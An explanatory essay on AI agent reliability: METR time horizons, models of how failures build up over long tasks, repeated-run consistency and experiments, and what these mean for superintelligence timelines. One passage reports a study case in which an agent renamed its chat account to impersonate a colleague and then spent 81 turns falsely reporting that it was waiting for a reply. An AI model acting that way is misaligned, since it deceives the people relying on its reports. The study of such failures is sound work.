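# Implications of agent reliability limits for agentic superintelligence timelines

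## Agents, reliability and what the forecasts are about

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person directing each step. By November 2026 the best agents could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about a work week, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported. They also fail a great deal, and they fail more as tasks get longer. When the research institute Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work that month, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

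Whether these failures should change a forecast of when agents will surpass people at nearly all work depends on what fails, how often, and above all which event the forecast is about. The failures could justify a later date, since an agent that botches half of all long assignments cannot replace a worker. But a forecast extrapolated from agents' measured success rates already includes the failures, so adding a delay would count them twice. An earlier date may even be justified if unreliability is the main thing holding back otherwise very capable systems and could be fixed quickly.

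Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds at tasks of a given kind, as distinct from whether it can ever succeed. In one task from a widely used test of agents, the agent gets data in one format, along with example files showing the target format, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them. People need about 56 minutes. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of eight can do the task, in the sense that matters for a list of AI capabilities. But if a firm uses that agent for a hundred such conversions, around fifty of the programs will be wrong, and somebody has to check all hundred unless the firm has an easy way to tell which ones. With an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100, the firm might stop checking, depending on how much harm one bad conversion would do. Both agents can do the task, but the less reliable one requires more human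 attention.

Agentic superintelligence, the last milestone in these forecasts, means AI agents that outperform the best human experts at virtually all tasks, including long projects without supervision. Working without supervision requires reliability. An agent that beats the best expert in one attempt out of five, and relies on a person to pick out the good attempt, does not qualify. A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a capability like this will arrive.

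### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the numbers in this debate come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes rating an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it can complete with a stated probability.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, explained why it uses task length. He pointed out that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on the rarity of the required expertise would miss that weakness. He thought length comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called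 that idea mushy. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the fair worry that timing only people who can do a task may understate real differences in difficulty. For example, people who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer for it than other people need to multiply two numbers by hand. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out.

The measurement originally used 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest takes eight hours, and the goal is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast. Software scores every answer, so each task needs a clear criterion of success.

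METR then measures how long the tasks take people. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

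The calculation leaves out failed human attempts. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, so the human baseline is itself not very reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises AI models' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR defines an agent as a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its loop of acting and reading the results. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

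The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities) of success against the logarithm of human time. One can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes people, h the agent's 50% horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For the 80% horizon one solves for the t that makes p equal to 0.8, which gives h divided by 4^(1/β).

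An agent's reliability gap is the distance between its time horizons at two success rates, such as 50% and 80%. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, tdo (2025), in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 should complete one in five of the tasks that take people twelve and a half hours, so its success rate declines gradually beyond the 50% horizon. A gap of this size is normal. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

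Extending the formula to a 99% success rate gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. That figure deserves little trust, partly because success rates jump between tasks under a minute and longer ones, which the smooth curve cannot fit. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measuring them would take many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. So nobody has measured horizons well at the high success rates that matter most for unsupervised work.

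### What the number does not mean

MIT Technology Review has described METR's chart of time horizons as often misinterpreted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most common misreading is probably that an agent with a two-hour horizon works on its own for two hours. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and an agent that runs for three days has not thereby shown a three-day horizon. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

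An agent with a given time horizon also can't necessarily do every job of that length. METR's human testers started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it, and that the contractors' times better predicted how agents performed. Taken at face value, an eight-hour horizon would then correspond to about half an hour to an hour and a half of a maintainer's work. Agents also did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as ones in a changing environment. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR began to estimate horizons in other fields from thinner data; it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. In *The Most Important Charts in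 AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never the rest. This is the most important distinction for reliability. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the remainder. Only the tasks with varying results show unreliability in the strict sense. Where GPT-5 always failed, it lacked some ability, and running it again would not have helped. A time horizon does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same time horizon as one whose results vary from run to run.

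The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. When METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 117 to 480. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set estimated at eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time (how long the best agents' horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR has since added much longer tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

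Increasing the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

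### The milestones forecasters use

A horizon measures performance on a set of tasks, whereas a timeline forecast predicts when a particular event will happen. The most widely used definitions of such events in this debate come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

Its first milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as a coding AI that the leading AI company would keep if it had to give up either the AI or its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition: if the system were available today and had 5% of the company's computing power, the company would progress as fast with the AI and no human coders as with human coders and no AI. Human researchers could still choose projects and notice odd results, but with no engineers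 to help when an agent got stuck, the agents would have to handle whole software projects. No one knows how long a horizon that requires. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, he and his co-authors said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

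The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group now expects this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Besides coding, it requires what the group calls research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The AI would have to work unsupervised for long periods, because no human researcher would remain to notice that the whole programme had gone in the wrong direction months earlier.

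The group's next milestone is TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Many of those jobs consist of projects that run for months, so TED-AI requires sustained work across nearly every field, though the remaining 5% might include the jobs where a rare mistake is ruinous. Agentic superintelligence is slightly beyond TED-AI, because its agents outperform the experts that TED-AI only has to match. The group reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a more distant milestone, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

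These definitions compare what gets done with and without people, and none includes a success rate. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) sorts such comparisons into three grades in *Six milestones for AI automation*. A field reaches adequacy when AIs could make any progress with every human gone, parity when losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed progress up. The Automated Coder is parity in coding. AIs can reach parity while still failing fairly often, because they may produce more than the humans would anyway, provided something catches the failures that matter.

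Adequacy includes a test of reliability. In April 2026, Cotra guessed that AI research left entirely to agents would stall within weeks because the agents would get "catastrophically stuck", though she thought tens of thousands of agents writing horrendous code might push the frontier forward a little over several years. She also warned that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Two people who agree about agents can therefore still give forecasts that differ by that much.

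### What a reliability limit could change

If agents stay unreliable on long tasks for some years, that could delay the first superhuman performance, the wide use of superhuman agents, or the progress that follows. A delay to one would not necessarily delay the others.

The first superhuman performance will probably happen inside an AI company, with a great deal of computing power and people who know how the system tends to behave. The company can make many attempts at each problem, so unreliability delays this milestone only to the extent that retrying and checking can't make up for it. That is most likely on long projects where nobody can tell early on whether the work is going well.

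Wide use depends on customers, insurers and regulators, and on how much a failure would harm them. The definition of TED-AI covers what a system could automate, not whether anyone lets it. Cotra makes a similar point about adequacy, a threshold the world could pass without noticing because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. Unreliable agents still sell well when people supervise them. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. A reliability limit could delay unsupervised use, probably for longer in a hospital than in a games studio. A forecast of superhuman agents in a laboratory next year is therefore compatible with a forecast that they are decades away from running hospitals.

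The AI Futures Model separates the arrival of the Automated Coder from the speed of progress afterwards. METR's trend is central to the forecast up to the Automated Coder. After that, the horizon keeps growing but does not directly affect the results, which depend on how fast research taste and the efficiency of automated coding improve. In some simulations, progress from Superhuman AI Researcher to artificial superintelligence takes only months, while in others it fizzles out and can resume only with more computing power. In this model, slower growth in reliability delays the starting point but does not in itself slow later progress, although simulations that start late also tend to run slower. That separation is open to doubt, because AI researchers whose mistakes go unnoticed for months would waste experiments as well as time, and in the model AI companies run short of computing power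 for experiments.

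## How failures add up over a long task

METR's measurements of agents' success rates are most precise near 50%. Unsupervised work needs far higher rates, and extrapolating to them requires an assumption about why long tasks fail. One bad step may be enough to ruin a task, or longer tasks may be more likely to contain something too hard for the agent. These assumptions produce curves that are similar near 50% but diverge at 99%.

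### A chain of independent steps

Suppose a task takes N steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then

p^N

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes all n steps of a task with probability p^n. This probability falls below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99, and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. For an overall success rate of s, the agent can take at most ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

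Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic lesson from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time. But tasks must be much shorter for an agent to complete them reliably. The agent with p = 0.999 has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but a 99% chance only if the task is ten steps or shorter. To complete all 693 steps 99% of the time, it could make no more than about one error in 69,000 steps.

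In real work, a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task. Programmers write code that crashes, read the error message and fix it, and agents do this too. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693, with no gain in first-try accuracy. Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 had done so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon, though o1 was also failing on harder tasks.

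The formula also leaves out the possibility that one error makes later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that needs no planning. They gave AI models a dictionary pairing five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below one half within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models did somewhat worse than at the start, so the length of the task also lowers accuracy.

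Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before answering did not show the effect. They could also carry out far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Under the p^N formula, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps without an error implies about one error per 3,000 steps.

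Agents may find it harder to correct mistaken beliefs than arithmetic errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs analysed, evidence against the original error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response ever removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs. In these runs, at least, one early error did ruin the result, much as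 the simple formula assumes.

### A half-life in human time

A step has no natural size, since opening a file and redesigning a database could each count as one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by counting minutes of human work. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. That is, its chance of failing in the next human-minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. The chance of success on a task that takes people time t is then

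2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its hazard rate is about 1.15% per human-minute.

On this account, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, however the task is divided. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't be counted on to finish a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

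Ord plotted this curve against METR's data for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He called the results only suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

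People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would give them a 6% chance of success at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. (Ord's text mistakenly gives 6% as the twelve-hour prediction.) People may be better than AI agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. But METR also pooled people of different abilities, and Ord pointed out that the success rate of a mixed group falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard rate, because the most able people account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

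The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also fits the half-life model poorly, because a constant hazard rate would give a 30-minute task 15 times the accumulated risk of a 2-minute one.

### A hazard rate that falls as the task goes on

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of when machines break down and patients die. The chance of success becomes

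2^(−(t/h)^k)

The extra number k, called the shape, sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when k = 1, and the formula reduces to the half-life model. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls when k is below 1.

Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of k at about 0.6, while *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. For people, k is about 0.37.

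With k = 0.6, an agent's hazard rate 100 human-minutes into a task is 40% of its rate at 10 human-minutes. For people, the figure is 23%. The rate may decline because misreading the instructions or choosing a hopeless approach tends to happen early, and whoever gets past that point has probably understood the problem. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. This is only weak evidence that the hazard rate is higher early in a task, because the annotation rules called for the earliest error and because an agent stuck in a loop lengthens its own run, which makes the error appear relatively earlier.

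For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person and two imaginary agents all have a 50% horizon of one hour. On an eight-hour task, the person succeeds 22% of the time, the agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 9% of the time, and the agent with a constant hazard rate succeeds 0.4% of the time. On a task of seven and a half minutes, the success rates are 73%, 82% and 92% respectively. The revision therefore improves the outlook for very long tasks but makes it harder to get short tasks done almost without fail.

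According to Ord, k has changed little as AI models have improved, while the hazard rate has shrunk by the same factor at every stage of a task. If that continues, agents' horizons at every success rate will grow by the same factor, and the reliability gap will stay the same in proportion. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to break the pattern because its 50% horizon was outstanding but its 80% horizon was only average, which is what a k closer to the human value would produce. Its estimated k was ordinary, which puzzled him, and he suspected noise in the data for individual models.

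None of this proves that the hazard rate falls during an individual run. The same kind of curve can arise if each task has a constant hazard rate but the rates differ between tasks. Zhao shows that a single success curve cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Length as a difficulty rating

Kwa and colleagues adapted METR's own curve from item response theory, which exam designers use to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, based on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. They used the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. The curve involves no steps or hazard rate, and on this reading the length of an eight-hour task is mainly a measure of its difficulty.

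Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, gives a reason to expect such a curve. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is likelier to include a particularly hard one, and Hilton supposes that the hardest one decides the outcome. In his toy version, one draws n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the AI model from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

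n_M / (n_M + n_T)

Bradley–Terry scores rate competitors so that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their scores. If n_T is proportional to human time, this is METR's formula with a slope β of exactly 1. An agent with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on about 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 25% and 6% under the half-life model.

The prediction does fairly well. The slopes in METR's original fits run from 0.71 to 1.13 for AI models and are mostly a little under 1, as one would expect if the human times are noisy. The slope for people is 0.56. Hilton also predicted that different AI models should have similar slopes. Since then, both METR (2026) and Nguyen and Fithian have found that one slope shared by all models predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each. This somewhat supports his prediction, although it may only mean that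 there is too little data to estimate each model's slope.

Hilton concedes that his version leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one, just as Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord welcomed the idea of varying difficulty but thought it more natural for an agent to face the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success. He wasn't sure what curve would result. If the chances vary independently from one subtask to the next, the curve is again exponential, because the average success rate is the average chance raised to the power of the number of subtasks. The slower decline in METR's data requires either differences between whole tasks or a hazard rate that actually falls.

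If agents fail long tasks mainly because of careless slips, catching those slips would let them complete longer tasks. But if success depends on whether an agent can do the hardest part, an agent that never slipped would still fail any task whose hardest part was beyond its ability.

### From the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon

Solving each curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate s. The table shows this horizon as a multiple of the 50% horizon h, using round parameters close to the fitted ones. The last column gives the horizon for an agent whose 50% horizon is ten hours.

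| Curve | Chance of success | Horizon at success rate s, divided by h | 80% | 99% | 99% horizon when h is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 2^(−t/h) | ln(1/s) / ln 2 | 0.32 | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2^(−(t/h)^k) | (ln(1/s) / ln 2)^(1/k) | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 31 seconds |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.8 | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | (1/s − 1)^(1/β) | 0.18 | 0.003 | 2 minutes |
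| Hilton's version, β = 1 | 1 / (1 + t/h) | 1/s − 1 | 0.25 | 0.0101 | 6 minutes |

All four curves agree at 50% by construction. At 80% they differ by about a factor of two. At 99% the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 17, or about four doublings of the horizon, so the choice of curve can change a forecast substantially.

At high success rates, the chance of failure on each curve is roughly proportional to a power of the task's length, so every tenfold cut in the allowed failure rate shortens the horizon by a fixed factor. The gap widens because that factor differs between curves. It is 10 for a constant hazard rate or Hilton's version, 18 for METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, and 46 for the Weibull curve. At 99.9% success, the constant-hazard horizon is nearly 80 times the Weibull one.

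Measurements at 80% count against the half-life model. Its constant hazard rate would make 80% horizons only three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues measured them as four to six times shorter. Their range corresponds to slopes of 0.77 to 1 on METR's curve and to Weibull shapes of 0.63 to 0.82, which overlaps well with Hamilton's estimates. METR's curve and the Weibull curve also disagree less when both have to match the same 50% and 80% horizons. For GPT-5, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 14 seconds, compared with half a minute on METR's curve. The half-life model, which can match only the 50% figure, gives two minutes.

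The 80% horizon also depends on how an agent does on tasks it rarely completes. As METR (2026) explains, a single curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit every task at once, so better results on those tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

Failures on trivial tasks have a similarly large effect. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them make the whole curve shallower. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

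A small error in the slope causes a large error in the 99% horizon. Raising the slope from 0.8 to 1 lengthens the 80% horizon by about 40% but triples the 99% horizon. Ord reports that, for Hamilton's fitted curves, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, compared with about a quarter in the table. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord still leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He thought the bigger lesson might be that nobody knows which is right.

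At very high success rates, task length may not be what matters most. One of the alternatives METR tried caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under that cap, agents can't reach 99.9% on even the shortest task, so a 99.9% horizon does not exist. METR's own testers failed 13 of 249 attempts at tasks of 30 seconds or less. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull shape for people implies a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. That figure probably reflects slips, misunderstandings and faulty tasks more than any limit on how long a professional can work reliably, and the same could be true of the figures for agents.

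METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero. For now, METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. All the curves in the table imply the same if their slopes stay fixed, but they start from 99% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten.

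## What repeated runs and step-by-step tests show

On Ord's revised curve, an agent that has worked on a task for three hours without failing is less likely to fail in the fourth hour than it was in the first. That would make long projects more feasible. METR's data cannot establish this because METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and the success rate at each length does not show when in a task the failures happen.

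### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of human work on an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one. These chances stay the same throughout the task. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²) and 33% of four-hour tasks.

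Calculated from those totals alone, the agent's chance of failing is 50% in the first hour and, if it survives, 18% in the second. The rate drops even though no task became less likely to fail, because most of the hard tasks had already failed and nine in ten of the survivors were easy.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proved that any METR curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. In METR's newer data, 19 of the 20 models Zhao examined have such a curve. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rate rises, since in Zhao's model it shows only that the shape k within a task is at least β. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and widely varying difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 Ord considers typical of AI models.

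The success rates on Ord's curve describe the task set as a whole, so they do not depend on which explanation is right. But it no longer follows that an agent well into a long job has passed the stage where it is most likely to fail.

### How often repeated runs agree

Running each task several times shows whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the example above, an agent that completes a one-hour task once will probably complete it again, because the task was probably an easy one. An agent that tries the same task twice therefore succeeds both times in 41% of cases. If every one-hour task had the same 50% chance of success, that figure would be only 25%.

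Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times in METR's runs, 83% of the time the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They calculated that this would have happened about 60% of the time if the chance of success had depended only on the AI and the task's length, with each run otherwise independent. (That figure is already high because AIs almost always succeed at very short tasks and fail at very long ones.) The gap of 23 percentage points suggests that some tasks suit a given AI much better than others of the same length.

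Repeated-run consistency, the chance that several runs of the same task all succeed, shows how large the remaining disagreement is. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which required four successes out of four instead of one out of one. This made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. An agent with a two-hour horizon would thus have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 50 minutes four times in a row.

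The drop would be much larger if all tasks of a given length were equally hard. To succeed four times in a row half the time, an agent would then need an 84% chance of success on each run, and on METR's curve, with a slope between 0.8 and 1, that would shorten the horizon by a factor of five to eight. If the agent always passed or always failed any given task, the horizon would not shrink at all. The measured drop is a factor of about 2.4, or one and a quarter doublings, which is roughly halfway between these extremes on a log scale.

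Much of what looks like unreliability is consistent failure on particular tasks. For example, GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks. Less variation between runs would not have helped it with those, and for the same reason, retrying helps less than you would expect from an average success rate.

Some unanimous failures may reflect faulty tasks rather than weak agents. Runs that METR launched together might also agree because they shared a technical problem. Zhao tested for extra agreement among runs from the same batch and found no clear sign of it, but the test would usually miss a modest effect.

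Agents are still inconsistent across repeated runs. A public tracker run by Princeton researchers reports a substantial gap, for every model it covers, between the tasks an agent can solve at least once and those it solves every time. The agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but carry them out in a different order. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. That is a steep fall, but the figure would have been about 2% if runs were independent and every task had the same 61% chance of success.

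Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks and again found that the runs did not behave like independent trials. Task length affected scores far more in some kinds of work than in others. On software tasks, the average score, which included partial credit, fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The lengths were mostly estimates, so the comparison is rough, but it is another sign that the time a task takes a person captures only part of what makes it hard for an agent.

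### What METR's repeated runs imply about hazard rates

Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice as at a two-hour task once (41% in the example). If the rate falls during a task, two one-hour successes are less likely than one two-hour success, because the first hour is riskier than the second. If the rate rises, they are more likely.

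Zhao applied this comparison to METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. None of the several hundred combinations of models and analysis choices gave a 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard rate.

For the strongest models, the evidence instead suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, which corresponds to a k above 1. In the older set, the estimates of k for the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes ran from 2.2 to 4.1, and every interval lay above 1. With a k of 2, the second half of a task carries three times the risk of the first half, compared with about half the risk at Ord's typical k of 0.6. In the newer set, nine of the ten strongest models also had intervals above 1, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

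These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent and that METR's decisions to repeat or discard runs did not depend on the results. They also assume that the logistic curve has the right shape and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length.

Reading the result as a hazard rate within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, METR's data can look the same as if the risk rose during the task. Zhao proves that no analysis of final outcomes alone can distinguish these cases unless the data contradict the assumption outright, for example because agents succeed more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

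### The same steps inside a longer task

Testing the prefix assumption requires giving an AI model the same steps in a short task and a long one. Zhao did this in four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs of every problem at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses in advance, in dated documents rather than a public registry.

Each problem gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At every step, the model multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second:

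x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

Every result in the problems is between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic is easy. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are identical to the 24-step version.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on 24-step problems. When the problems had 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs. It did worse on the longer version of 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The gap was 15.5 percentage points in the pilot and 14, 13 and 9.5 points in later comparisons with the same model. When Zhao doubled the length from 48 to 96 steps for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, success on the first 48 fell by 31.5 points.

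Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Zhao separated this from the effect of the extra work by giving the model lists of 48 entries and asking for only the first 24 values. The longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, more than the whole 9.5-point gap in that experiment. Asking for more values had little effect, and an extra sentence in the prompt telling the model where to stop may have helped slightly. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the fragments of text that models read), far less text than researchers usually use to study such problems. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more values also clearly lowered the score.

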